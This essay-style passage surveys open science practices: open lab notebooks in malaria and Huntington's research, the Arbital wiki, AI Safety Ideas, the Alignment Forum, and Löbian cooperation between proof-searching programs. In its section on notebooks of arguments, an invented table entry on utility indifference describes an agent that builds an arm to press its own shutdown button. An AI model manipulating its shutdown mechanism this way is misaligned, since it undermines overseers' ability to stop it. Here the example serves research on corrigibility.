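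The Sydney laboratory lacked the equipment to measure how well a separation had worked, so the team asked for help in online discussion groups. In a LinkedIn group for process chemists, 11 scientists who were new to the project posted 20 comments. Syncom, a Dutch research company, offered to test a range of acids for free. The team sent it one gram of material, and Syncom found both a way to measure the result and an acid that worked. Årdal and Røttingen say that Syncom took weeks to do tasks that would probably have taken the team months.

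The product of Syncom's first separation was about 83 percent the wanted form and 17 percent the other. The Sydney team then found a more convenient acid, and after one further crystallisation the team's product was about 98.5 percent the wanted form. The yield was 33 percent, out of a possible 50 percent.

By the end, 37 people had contributed, some with a single comment. Six were on Todd's team, 15 were other academics, and four came from industry. Half of the project's new posts received comments. The project cost about US$330,000.

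WHO had asked another company to work on the same problem without communicating with the open project. The company found a similar method that gave a 37 percent yield, with about 97 percent of the product in the wanted form. The useful chemistry therefore did not depend on openness. Openness may still have made the work faster or cheaper, but Woelfle and colleagues do not compare the two teams' time or costs.

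Årdal and Røttingen compared Todd's project with a much larger tuberculosis project in India, which had 451 contributors. Its website held 363 laboratory notebooks, and 95 percent of them had no comments. People had to register and wait two or three working days to see the research. Groups also usually discussed their results in meetings and by video call before posting them, so there may have been little left to decide by the time an outsider could read a notebook.

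### Open Source Malaria

Todd's group then tried to discover new drugs in the open through Open Source Malaria, which began in 2011 with molecules that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had published. The project aimed to get one compound into a Phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people.

*Open source drug discovery* (Robertson, Ylioja and colleagues, 2013) lists the project's Six Laws. The first three are that participants share all data and ideas, anyone can join at any level, and nobody takes out patents. The fourth and fifth are that the best form of criticism is a suggestion and that public discussion is much more valuable than private email. The sixth is that the project is bigger than any one laboratory and belongs to none of them.

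The rule about criticism suits chemistry, where someone who doubts a method can usually propose another experiment. It might be unhelpful in conceptual alignment research, because someone who finds a counterexample should post it even if they don't know how to fix the proposal.

The project's members put their data in the notebooks, but they did not expect newcomers to read these from the beginning. They also posted regular updates on a blog and kept a wiki page called "Story so far", which they changed only when the project had achieved something. The page had received about 6,000 visits by 2013. Todd had made the praziquantel work easy to join in much the same way, by regularly posting a summary of progress and a list of what the team needed next.

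The project's fourth series of compounds has been its most visible success. *Synthesis and characterisation of new antimalarial fluorinated triazolopyrazine compounds* reports that some of them halve the parasite's growth in the laboratory at only 16 nanomolar. Chemists were still publishing on that family of molecules in 2025, as in *Investigations of amination reactions on an antimalarial 1,2,4-triazolo[4,3-a]pyrazine scaffold*.

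Progress towards a drug has been slow. In November 2025, *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa by accelerating drug discovery through data science* described the consortium as still working on several series of potential "hits", early candidates a long way from a trial. Most conventional drug projects fail too, so the lack of a drug after 14 years is weak evidence about whether openness helped or hindered. The format has spread to projects on antibiotic-resistant bacteria and on mycetoma, a fungal infection.

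### The Structural Genomics Consortium's notebooks

Rachel Harding began an open notebook on Huntington's disease as a postdoctoral researcher at the Structural Genomics Consortium in Toronto, which studies protein structures and shares its results freely. After each experiment she uploads the methods, data and analysis to Zenodo, a public archive that dates each record and gives it a permanent identifier. She then writes a blog post explaining the experiment to non-specialists and suggesting what to do next.

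The consortium extended her approach in January 2018 with openlabnotebooks.org. In *Open laboratory notebooks*, Schapira and Harding (2019) report that the site started with 12 scientists and had 23, from six institutions, by the end of its first year. One popular record, on the structure of a protein called USP5, had 821 unique views and 324 downloads. But readers posted "very few comments", even though Schapira and Harding were relying on comments to catch mistakes. A large drug company did contact one contributor directly to discuss results, so counting public comments misses some of the response.

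Harding credits her notebook with starting collaborations with more than ten laboratories and helping her get grants. Ray Truant and Susan Lea, two of the senior scientists she named in 2019, are co-authors on a 20-author study of the protein involved in Huntington's disease, *Huntingtin structure is orchestrated by HAP40* (Harding, Deme and colleagues, 2021). Lea also worked on a 2025 preprint from the same research programme, *High-Affinity, Structure-Validated and Selective Macrocyclic Peptide Tools* (Wolf, Fanti and colleagues). The collaborations lasted and produced research, but only Harding's own account connects them to the notebook, and the consortium already shared data and materials widely.

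### Scooping, patents and extra work

Scientists often fear that a rival will use their notebook to publish first. Advocates of open notebooks reply that a dated public record proves who had the idea. UsefulChem (2007) suggested that a plagiarism case would be easier to settle with documents that a third party had dated and a search engine had indexed than with documents sent to a few people in the field. Harding says that the identifiers on her records have protected her from being scooped.

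This is all testimony from enthusiasts. A dated entry can help someone claim credit afterwards, but it does not stop a rival from publishing first. People who lost a paper this way may have closed their notebooks, and would be less likely to write about the experience. Schapira and Harding accept that an open notebook probably increases the risk of being scooped, but say it is too early to know by how much. They called for a comparison with less open researchers because nobody had evaluated the practice systematically. Robertson and colleagues answer "Will I get scooped?" with "Possibly", and suggest choosing another problem if somebody else could do the work quickly.

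Losing patent rights is a more definite drawback. In most countries, inventors cannot patent an invention after publishing it in a notebook, though the United States gives them a year to apply. Bradley thought blocking patents could be good when they kept medicines from people who needed them. He and a colleague, Andrew Lang, used Todd's notebook to work out that the Ugi reaction could make the compounds Todd wanted. After they tried it, Todd found that somebody had recently obtained a German patent on the process. Bradley regretted not doing the experiment and publishing it three or four years earlier, when it might have blocked the patent.

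The best-known notebooks come from areas where these risks are relatively small. The blog Trial and Error notes that the practice first took hold in chemistry teaching and in research with limited commercial value, such as antimalarials. Good experiences there may not carry over to a more competitive field. Alignment researchers rarely have anything to patent, but they compete for jobs and funding, so the worry about credit remains.

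Writing for outsiders also takes time. Schapira and Harding say an open notebook should, with practice, take no longer than an ordinary one. This seems unlikely for their own format, which adds a blog post for non-specialists to every record. According to Sciencebase's report of a talk by Neylon, graduate students were reluctant to take on more work or to make their work public. One praziquantel researcher spent longer checking results before posting them. Newcomers to the open drug projects often preferred private email, partly because they feared being wrong in public.

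Few laboratories have adopted the practice. Bradley told Poynder in 2010 that the share of scientists working openly was still very small, and in 2019 Harding wrote that many who tried it soon gave up or stopped updating regularly. The Synaptic Leap opened with communities for four diseases, but only Todd's stayed consistently active.

Parts of an open notebook can be lost even when its author is dedicated. Bradley kept backup copies in his university's library and printed some of the data as books. By 2019 the wiki holding his notebook's raw data had gone offline, though the notebook itself was still online.

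### What a notebook of arguments would contain

A notebook on conceptual alignment research could follow the layout of experiment 003. The right-hand column below is an invented entry on utility indifference, the 2015 proposal for an agent that has no preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button.

| Part of the entry | Experiment 003 | Invented entry on utility indifference |
|---|---|---|
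| Aim | Join four ingredients and close the ring | Give the agent no reason to influence the button |
| Attempt | Amounts, order and timing | The exact formula and the model of the agent's choices |
| Raw record | Timed samples and instrument readings | Every case tried, with the arithmetic |
| Failure | No sign of a closed ring | The agent builds an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails |
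| Suspected cause | Too little heat; solution too dilute | The agent can choose which outcomes count towards its score without a press |
| Next | Stronger solution, different solvent | Look for a correction that the agent cannot raise this way |

The coin case is much like raw data, because readers can redo the arithmetic and decide for themselves what it means. A discarded definition is also useful if the author keeps its exact wording and the example that ruled it out. An author could give a rejected proposal a label like "DONOTUSE" and link to the counterexample, so that readers would know it was rejected and why.

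Other entries would be harder to check. Suppose a researcher abandons a definition of deception because it no longer seems to capture what matters. Readers can see that the definition was dropped, but they have only the researcher's word for why. In chemistry, by contrast, someone who distrusts a student's interpretation can check the instrument reading. The alignment researcher would also need to write the reason down at once, before forgetting it.

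Gaps in a notebook of conceptual research would also be less informative. Bradley found that people were more willing to help when they could assume he had not done any experiment missing from his notebook. But people reject many ideas without writing them down, so if a notebook does not mention an obvious solution, the author may have dismissed it years ago.

Some of this writing already appears in alignment researchers' short informal posts and in shared notebooks such as the nLab. In an open notebook, researchers would also record each attempt in order and say why it ended.

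### Could a stranger carry on?

Bradley and Lang are the best example of people continuing from someone else's notebook. They read Todd's entries, saw what he had not tried and did it themselves. But they were experts on a similar problem and already knew the reaction. One of Lang's students, David Bulger, spent a few weeks in Bradley's laboratory learning to make Ugi products, then a couple of weeks with Neylon learning to test them. He went home and kept working in Neylon's online notebook only after this training.

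Neylon tried a different test in *Replication of Usefulchem Exp098 continued*. He took a UsefulChem experiment that its authors had revised over many weeks and re-entered it in his own system, reusing as much of the original text as he could. This tests whether an outsider can follow the record, although Neylon only copied the notes and did not repeat the chemistry.

In 2017, Buck Shlegeris, a programmer interested in AI alignment, proposed a stricter test, a game called relay programming. The organiser emails the first player a hard problem, such as finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. The player has ten minutes to work on it and write the email that the second player will receive. A new player takes over every ten minutes until someone solves the problem.

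A player who cannot solve the problem in time has to leave useful instructions. Shlegeris suggested keeping a task list at the top of the email. The first player might spot three possible approaches and ask later players to investigate each one and summarise how promising it looks. Another player would read the summaries and pursue the best approach, with instructions to come back to the list if it failed. When the list ran out, the next player would write down the lessons so far and start again.

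Shlegeris thought he had a 75 percent chance of solving the cube problem alone in five hours, the equivalent of 30 ten-minute turns. He did not know how much longer a relay would take. He guessed that a relay would less than double the time needed to build the visible part of an app, unless the previous programmer had a very different style. He doubted that any number of copies of himself, working ten minutes each, could translate a complicated sentence into idiomatic French.

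Conceptual alignment research may be closer to the translation. Where programmers differ in style, one player might think of shutdown as a problem about preferences and the next might treat it as a signalling game. Ten minutes is also far too short to absorb most of the arguments, though turns could last a day or a week.

Alignment researchers could run a version of the relay by giving a real notebook to someone who had never spoken to its author. They would see whether that person could say which ideas had failed and why, and then add something new. Comparing the results with those of a second group, given only the published paper, would show how much the notebook had helped. The new contribution would be difficult to judge. An answer to the cube problem is either right or wrong, but a relay team working on an alignment proposal could pass along an early mistake that none of its members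 noticed. The organisers could get a partial measure by choosing an old proposal with a known flaw, leaving any mention of the flaw out of the notebook, and counting how many turns it took someone to find it.

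## Arbital: a wiki built for alignment explanations

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult ideas, and its founders most wanted it to explain AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, designed it. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, started building it in January 2015 and gave up at the end of 2017. Unlike the Tricki, Arbital had investors, full-time programmers and software written for the purpose, but it still ran short of writers. The fullest account is Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), which Yudkowsky and the other two team members reviewed before publication.

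### One address for each concept

Yudkowsky explained Arbital's aim on the site itself. Anyone can look up the population of Melbourne on Wikipedia, but it is harder to learn Bayes' rule there, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. An explanation that suits a programmer will lose a high-school student, and one written for the student will bore a mathematician. If Wikipedia had a separate page for each kind of reader, people would struggle to find the right one.

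Yudkowsky wanted every concept to have a single web address that worked for everyone. He hoped eventually to do the same for disputes, by recording every branch of an argument and who believed what in one place, so that people would no longer have to repeat the same argument all over the internet.

Arbital used "requisites", its name for units of knowledge, to order pages for each reader. Authors marked which requisites a page taught and which it required, and the site recorded which ones each reader already had. Suppose a page on utility indifference requires expected utility, the page on expected utility requires probability, and the reader already understands probability. The site starts from utility indifference and looks for a page that teaches expected utility. It skips probability because the reader knows it, then presents the page on expected utility followed by the one on utility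 indifference.

If two pages teach the same thing, the program prefers the one with fewer requirements, other things being equal. If pages require one another in a circle, it breaks the circle arbitrarily, according to Arbital's description of the method. Such circles are usually mistakes in a mathematics course, but they may be unavoidable in conceptual alignment research, because a reader needs some idea of what a goal is to understand what an agent is, and vice versa.

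Readers could also switch between "lenses", alternative versions of a page that appeared as tabs. The page on uncountable infinities, for example, had a long explanation in words, and an author could add a short formal definition for mathematicians. An author who thought a page was too flawed to fix could write a competing lens, which might replace the original if it got more likes.

However, Arbital instructed authors not to create a lens to express disagreement with a page. They could instead vote against the page's conclusion or write a separate page. A simpler account of Thornley's shutdown proposal could therefore have been a lens, while Thorstad's objection to the proposal would have needed its own page. Readers would still have had to find and compare several pages on a disputed idea.

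Arbital allowed original research, which Wikipedia forbids. Arbital's *Learning from Wikipedia* argues that all settled science was once uncertain, and that a site that excludes uncertain work falls behind. Reviewers checked new pages and edits in mathematics. For more controversial subjects, Arbital's team planned a karma system that would give proven experts more say in disputes.

### From alignment to mathematics to debate

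Andreev turned the project down when Yudkowsky first suggested it in the summer of 2014. He had looked for similar attempts to organise knowledge and found a "huge graveyard" of them. He changed his mind in January 2015, after failing to find a better idea for a company. He reasoned that at worst he would have made a useful tool for Yudkowsky.

The team planned to work on explanations, debate, notifications, ratings and karma, roughly in that order. Yudkowsky's description of the design was 55 pages long. The team gave MIRI a private version at the end of 2015, but many months passed before anyone there besides Yudkowsky began to use it.

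Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team made mathematics Arbital's main subject. They feared that a site about alignment alone, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become widely accepted. People they consulted loved the idea of intuitive explanations of mathematics. The team invited authors, held a writing party and set up a chat channel. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote one to logarithms.

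At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages every week. It had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the team concluded that things were not going well.

Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar took over product decisions, and after about a month of deliberation they switched from explanations to debate. In early 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. He came back convinced that debate would fail too, because almost nobody would work to create the better discussions that almost everyone wanted. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with debate and eventually left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging site for mathematicians, burned out again, and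 began closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

### Rating a claim

The debate version centered on claims, which were pages containing one proposition each. Readers voted on a claim by giving a probability or marking how strongly they agreed. Bloggers could link to claims from their posts and reuse one another's claims, which kept the votes and comments on each claim in one place. The team had ruled out a branching tree of arguments and rebuttals because it would be hard to read and take a lot of work to maintain.

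Hoffman's *Improve comments by tagging claims* gives one reason for the feature. Commenters often pick at small factual details because these are easier to judge than an article's main argument. If the author marks the main claims, readers can find and respond to them.

A claim from January 2017 shows how this worked. Gallagher (2017), in *Scalable ways to associate evidence (pro or con) with claims*, proposed that linking evidence to claims would improve accuracy more than complex voting and reputation systems. One commenter weakly agreed but was not sure that either approach was much more valuable than the other. Another thought reputation systems were essential for a growing site. Andreev pointed out that evidence does not always count simply for or against a claim, citing general relativity's bearing on Newtonian physics as an example. Gallagher found the comments very helpful and decided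 that comparing the two approaches had muddied the discussion. She left the claim as it was and planned a post with several separate claims.

This useful criticism of a half-formed idea came from the comments. The votes could not have shown Gallagher that the question was badly framed. Other users had similar trouble with wording. Sanders complained that "many" in one claim could have meant 5, 50 or 500, so there was no way to know what people were agreeing with. The claim *Arbital claims are significantly more useful when they are fairly well-specified* defined "significantly" as at least 30 percent more valuable to people sharing their models of the world. One reader said that this did not make much sense, and the person who wrote the claim admitted that removing the ambiguity was harder than expected.

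In conceptual alignment research, an average rating could be misleading. Suppose two people rate the claim that Thornley's trained agents are useful. One judges usefulness by the share of available coins and says 90 percent, while the other judges it by total coins and says 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, which looks like uncertainty even though both people are confident. Ratings would work better on predictions, or on claims whose terms link to fixed definitions.

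Andreev judged claims "moderately successful" in a 2017 status post, *What's up with Arbital?*, but gave no figures for how many people voted or changed their minds.

### Why so few people wrote

Andreev's main explanation is that people, himself included, wanted to read good explanations but assumed someone else would write them. In 2017 he estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, and noted that its author would get little credit.

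Arbital also set a high standard, with an ideal mathematics page that resembled a section of an exceptionally clear and enjoyable textbook. Its guide for authors suggested choosing a project small enough to finish in less than a year. Its sketch for the Bayes guide sorted readers into four levels of mathematical ability, then by whether they knew algebra, logic, calculus or conditional probability.

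The team considered paying writers but decided that this would not scale, though it might still have been worth trying. At $50 an hour, an explanation that took ten hours to write would have cost $500, so a third of the money Arbital raised would have paid for 200 of them. Instead, the programmers spent a long time trying to make the requisites work on a set of about 30 pages. Few people could write as well as Yudkowsky or Soares, but even average pages would have given the team something to test the software on.

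Qiaochu Yuan was one of the people the team invited to write about mathematics in 2016, but made at most a handful of small edits and explained why in a comment on the postmortem. Yuan found writing on Math.StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, "if anything too easy and addictive". Each question there supplied a topic and showed what the asker was confused about, and Yuan's answers brought votes and often thanks. An Arbital author had to choose a topic and write for strangers, without knowing whether the page had helped anyone.

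Yuan also disliked writing in modules. An author who contributed a few pages to a sequence had to rely on other people's pages, which might be unclear, and match their presentation of the subject. Writing the whole sequence meant keeping track of everything an imaginary reader had learned so far. Yuan would have found it easier to explain logarithms to one person at a time.

The lack of credit mattered, although Arbital did record who had done what. Its page about itself, Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), lists eight editors and 25 likes for 2,591 views. That is about one like per hundred views, a weak response compared with thanks from the person who asked.

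Several people who commented on the status post instead blamed the limits on who could contribute. Ordinary users could only propose comments on other people's pages, because the team had worried about trolls. Someone who asked how to contribute was told there was a waiting list. Some pages also took up to 30 seconds to load, and one visitor thought a page was blank until its contents appeared. Andreev agreed that the team had probably been too closed. The limits may have kept many volunteers away, but they do not explain why people like Yuan, who had an invitation, were reluctant.

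Arbital's programmers wasted effort by building features before finding users. They built a question-and-answer system when there was nobody to ask or answer, and a way to run private copies of the site. One commenter on the postmortem suggested that they could have tested the idea by asking people to write before building anything, and by putting a few of Yudkowsky's explanations on a plain website. This would have revealed the shortage of writers much sooner, though it would not have fixed it.

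The team's reliance on Yudkowsky made this worse. He was the only person using the product seriously, and very few people write explanations as long and complex as his, so his needs were a poor guide to other people's. The programmers often had to wait for his decisions, and he frequently overruled them.

Yudkowsky disputes that the idea failed. In reply to the postmortem, he said that his design included incentives for writers, which the team never built, and that he never expected the versions it did build to attract many users. Andreev estimated that the finished software covered perhaps 15 percent of the vision in Yudkowsky's document, and thought nobody else could build the rest because the exact design was in Yudkowsky's head. Without a published design, outsiders cannot judge whether the incentives would have worked.

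The team's troubles after August 2016 suggest that Yudkowsky's control was not the main problem. Once the other three took charge, they argued over small details, worked more slowly, and still struggled to find willing contributors. The dependence on Yudkowsky and the early emphasis on features help explain why the team took so long to discover this shortage and respond to it. The shortage seems to have come from asking people to write long, modular pages for no particular reader. Yuan is only one witness, but the decline of the Tricki fits this explanation.

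### The Wikipedia objection

Wikipedia's contributors also choose their own topics, write for strangers and get little public credit. One reader of the postmortem pointed out that if Wikipedia did not exist, Yuan's reasons would seem to prove it impossible.

A founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter, and the seventh registered user of the Czech Wikipedia, answered that a dedicated community writes Wikipedia, not random visitors who click the edit button. The commenter said that members of this community get feedback, watch others improve their work, and gain responsibility and power over time. The commenter had spent much of their early effort setting up rules and procedures for settling disputes, and saw almost no such thinking in Arbital's history. Andreev agreed with the general criticism, but replied that Eric Bruylant, who knew the Wikipedia community, had worked part time on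 the chat channel and writing guidelines.

Small edits are also riskier in an explanation than in an encyclopedia article. A Wikipedia contributor can correct a date in one minute, and the correction is useful even if the rest of the article is poor, whereas changing one step of an explanation may confuse a reader who relied on the old wording three pages later. Another commenter, who had edited Wikipedia in its early days, recalled that its citation standards were much lower then, which made it easier to begin.

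Wikipedia shows that people will write a great deal without a byline when contributions can be small and the community rewards them. This is some evidence that an alignment wiki made of definitions, objections and links could work, since people could add these one at a time. It is weaker evidence that volunteers would write a coherent course on alignment together.

### The text after the platform

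Arbital failed as a company, but some readers still valued its pages. One reader of the postmortem rated the alignment pages above almost any other resource for giving people a concrete understanding of AI safety. Another had given up on understanding Bayes' rule before they and their daughter learned it from the Arbital guide. Both readers were enthusiasts, but they were praising the writing, which people could enjoy without caring about the site's plans.

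It is less clear whether the software improved the writing. Andreev could not tell how much of the Bayes guide's success was due to Arbital's format and how much to Yudkowsky's skill. A commenter on emmab's *Arbital scrape* guessed that the wiki features made the text at most about 30 percent more valuable than it would have been elsewhere. Language models can now adapt one explanation to many kinds of reader, which makes the lenses less necessary, but somebody still has to decide what the main version should say about a disputed idea.

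For alignment, that person was nearly always Yudkowsky. Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of the pages, lists his name beside almost all the alignment entries; one exception is Soares's page on corrigibility. The mathematics pages were more of a group effort, by Soares, Patrick Stevens, Kevin Clancy, Mark Chimes and others. The collection is a valuable record of how Yudkowsky saw the alignment problem around 2016, but it does not show that a wiki can combine the views of researchers who disagree.

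Arbital's text nearly became inaccessible. Around 2018, Stevens asked for a copy of the site's data and was told that providing one would be too difficult. In 2019 emmab, who found the site too slow to use, downloaded the pages and published them as plain files. The first copy lacked a dialogue about ideal prediction, which a later version restored.

In February 2025 the team behind the forum LessWrong moved Arbital's pages to its own wiki and introduced them in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Before the move, the team redesigned its wiki pages with a table of contents that is always visible. It kept Arbital's lenses as tabs. For example, Andreev and Yudkowsky's *More about Arbital* has six tabs, each showing its number of likes. The team also kept the links between broader and narrower topics.

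Some of the old claims became wiki pages, including Rogstad's *Claim-tagging is worth trying more broadly* from December 2016. LessWrong has its own feature for voting on probabilities, which people used in a *2025 Prediction Thread*. One user there wanted to vote before seeing anyone else's numbers, to avoid being influenced, and a developer replied that a setting already allowed this.

There is little evidence of what people have done with the imported pages since. The announcement received 288 points from LessWrong's voters, but that measures approval of the move, not use of the wiki. In mid-2026, the imported page about Arbital itself was still listed as last updated on 14 July 2016, and Arbital's page on requisites on 19 July 2016. People have little reason to revise instructions for a closed website, so these dates are almost no evidence of whether anyone has updated the alignment pages.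 The move saved the text and put it in front of an active community, but it is not yet clear whether that community will keep it up to date.

### AI Safety Ideas: a list in search of users

*AI Safety Ideas*, a smaller platform, tried to organise research that people had not yet done. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety programmes, opened it to the public in 2022. Anyone could browse or add research ideas, many of which came from Alignment Forum posts. The site was for people who could spare some time but could not move to London or Berkeley for a three-month programme.

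The developers planned to add a new set of features each month. Users would be able to state hypotheses, attach positive or negative results to them, find collaborators, and earn bounties and karma. Reviewed results were to have permanent identifiers by the following March. Together, these features could have served many of the purposes of an open notebook. The developers had interviewed 18 users. One of the four risks they listed was that the site would not gain traction.

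A commenter on the *AI Safety Ideas* announcement worried that the site would discourage newcomers from thinking beyond the field's usual assumptions. The developers agreed that it was biased towards existing approaches and hoped to broaden it later. The bias was hard to avoid because so many of the site's entries came from one community's posts.

AI Safety Ideas appears to have faded without a formal ending. A directory of opportunities, *Explore the AI Safety Ideas Platform*, still described it as a public tool in July 2025, but Apart Research's summary of its own work in 2024 listed its research, fellowship and weekend "sprints" and not the platform. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, which was online in July 2026, called for a live database of research questions and the latest progress on each. It reviewed the nearest existing resources without mentioning AI Safety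 Ideas.

Apart Research found many more participants for its hackathons, short events at which teams work on a research problem and submit a report. By November 2025, it had counted more than 5,000 participants, 45 hackathons and 485 research reports. Unlike an entry on a list, a hackathon gives people a deadline, teammates and someone waiting to read the result. But most participants have no reason to return to their topic afterwards, so someone else would have to connect the reports to one another.

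## The Agent Foundations Forum and the AI Alignment Forum

The wiki that took in Arbital's pages is part of LessWrong, a group blog and forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Much of the informal work on alignment has appeared there. A post takes far less work to write than an Arbital page did, because it can be a single doubt or a rough proposal. Readers may answer it the same day. Two specialised sites grew out of LessWrong. The Agent Foundations Forum opened to the public in 2015, and the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018.

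### From a mailing list to a forum

Many early users of the Agent Foundations Forum had written about decision theory on LessWrong or in a closed email group, according to the forum post *Welcome, new contributors!* MIRI helped build the site so that they could collaborate on mathematics where newcomers could find them. At first, according to the opening notice, *Welcome!*, anyone could read the forum but only invited people could post. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the public launch on 18 March.

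The founders of MathOverflow advised the organisers, who adopted a system of graded privileges similar to MathOverflow's. An outsider could submit a link to something posted elsewhere, but at first only members could see the link. One member's "Like" allowed other members to reply, and a second "Like" made the link public. People who linked to good work of their own could then get an invitation to join.

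MIRI wanted a separate site partly because of how LessWrong looked to outsiders. Academics who went there for the decision theory wondered why people were also discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter, according to *New forum for MIRI research*. Readers of that announcement objected to the new site's narrow scope. An early version of the rules excluded anything nobody could yet usefully formalise. One reader pointed out this might rule out the first attempts to formalise an idea, and could encourage people to add mathematics just for show. The organisers changed the rule to exclude "non-technical philosophizing" instead. Another reader thought theory developed apart from practical machine learning would be useless, and refused to take part.

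Raymond Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that by 2018 the Agent Foundations Forum had become difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. It also covered only one approach to alignment, the study of idealised agents, and Arnold wanted people with different approaches to talk to one another. LessWrong's programmers built the replacement. According to the EA Forum, the test version appeared on 10 July and the full site launched on 29 October. Habryka (2018) said in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research.

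The organisers' 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, says that a journal or conference might have been the best choice in the past, but that a forum offers immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking. It describes these ratings as a form of peer review. Unlike journal referees, who agree to read a whole paper and report on it, forum readers can vote without finishing the post.

### How a post reaches the forum

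The Alignment Forum has between 50 and 100 members, who can post without review and promote other people's work to it. Several existing members usually have to be excited about a person's work before that person can join, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. People who are not Alignment Forum members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes their work. Since August 2021 they have also been able to submit it to the Alignment Forum directly. Moderators decide within three days and give at least a one-sentence explanation if they reject it. During the review the post is already on LessWrong, where its author can edit it and read the comments, and it stays there if it is rejected.

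Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The Alignment Forum counts its karma separately, so its scores reflect the judgement of people closer to the field. LessWrong shows both scores.

Posts can be quite informal. According to the guide, researchers are welcome to post any thought they would mention to a colleague in the lab, and LessWrong has a "shortform" feature for thoughts too rough for a full post. A Concepts page sorts posts by topic for readers who arrive later. The organisers hope the forum will become the "archive and library of the field".

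The guide's own reading list suggests that keeping a library up to date is harder than starting one. One reader found the list in late 2021 and followed it literally, beginning with *Embedded Agency*, a series by two MIRI researchers. The reader found it a confusing introduction and did not realise there was much to read beyond the four series on the list. Another reader later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Someone who helped run the site agreed and offered to use any replacement paragraph a reader sent in.

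The forum's early users wanted both new research and summaries of earlier work, but nobody had the job of writing the summaries. Before the launch, 34 of these users rated how often they would like to see various kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they read). New theoretical research averaged 4.4, and explanations or summaries of earlier work averaged 3.7, or roughly one every few weeks.

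### Programs that cooperate by proof

LessWrong posts from around 2010 led to a theorem about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the version the theorem covers, each player submits a program that makes the choice and can read the other program's source code. The problem is to write a program that cooperates as often as possible but never with an opponent that defects.

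One answer, known to game theorists since at least the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. It is safe but fragile, because two versions written slightly differently will defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because if both programs try it, each simulates the other simulating it and neither ever finishes.

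In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, described two programs that check every possible proof up to some enormous length. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that both programs will make the same choice. Slepnev thought they would cooperate, but had studied the relevant logic for only four days and warned that the argument was probably wrong or incomplete.

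Barasz and colleagues use a slightly simpler version called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true". According to the theorem, the system can then prove X itself. Two FairBots cooperate for the following reasons:

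1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
2. Therefore, if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate.
3. Anyone can prove step 2 by reading the two programs, and step 2 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "both cooperate" as X.
4. There is therefore a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds it and cooperates.

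Both programs search for a proof of cooperation and neither searches for a proof of defection, so they don't end up both defecting. The programs don't need to be identical or even written in the same programming language. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and score more. LaVictoire, who co-wrote the paper, explained in a LessWrong post with the same title why this is a flaw. Anything that doesn't predict your actions can count as such a program, even a rock that happens not to fall on you, and you don't want to make concessions to it. PrudentBot therefore applies a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test, but the program that always cooperates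 doesn't.

| Program | Where it came from | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Academic game theory, 1980s | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Slepnev's posts, from 2010 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | MIRI workshop, 2013 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

### What the threads contributed

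Some of the first commenters on Slepnev's post wrongly argued that the search would fail because a program could not work out what it would do without already knowing the answer. Others asked better questions, such as whether all the intermediate proofs would stay within the length limit. Slepnev moved the argument to LessWrong's wiki and thanked the people who had checked it. One participant complained that mistaken criticisms were scoring +1 or +2 even after someone had refuted them, while correct replies stayed at 0 or +1. Voters later corrected most of these scores.

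The readers were less help in finding earlier research. In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia*, Slepnev described learning by accident that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had published work in 2004 on programs that read each other's code. Slepnev had searched the literature with the wrong keywords, and Patrick LaVictoire, then a mathematics postdoc, had also searched and found nothing. The academic papers covered CliqueBot's kind of cooperation but, as far as Slepnev knew, not cooperation through Löb's theorem.

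Slepnev began turning the work into a paper and posted sections of it in *Loebian cooperation version 2*, asking for corrections to the mathematics, notation and tone. One reader noticed that a combined proof would need slightly more symbols than the draft allowed, and Slepnev agreed and suggested a more general condition. Another reader recommended defining terms such as "computer program" before using them. Slepnev was still drafting the paper when these comments arrived, and they were the kind a good referee makes.

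The published paper came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Its six authors described a family of programs like FairBot in the language of provability logic, which deals with statements about what a system can prove. Two of them, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote software that calculated how any two reasonably simple members of the family would play. LaVictoire had already proposed a program called Masquerade on LessWrong, but it would not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found a better program, PrudentBot, only after it had the software.

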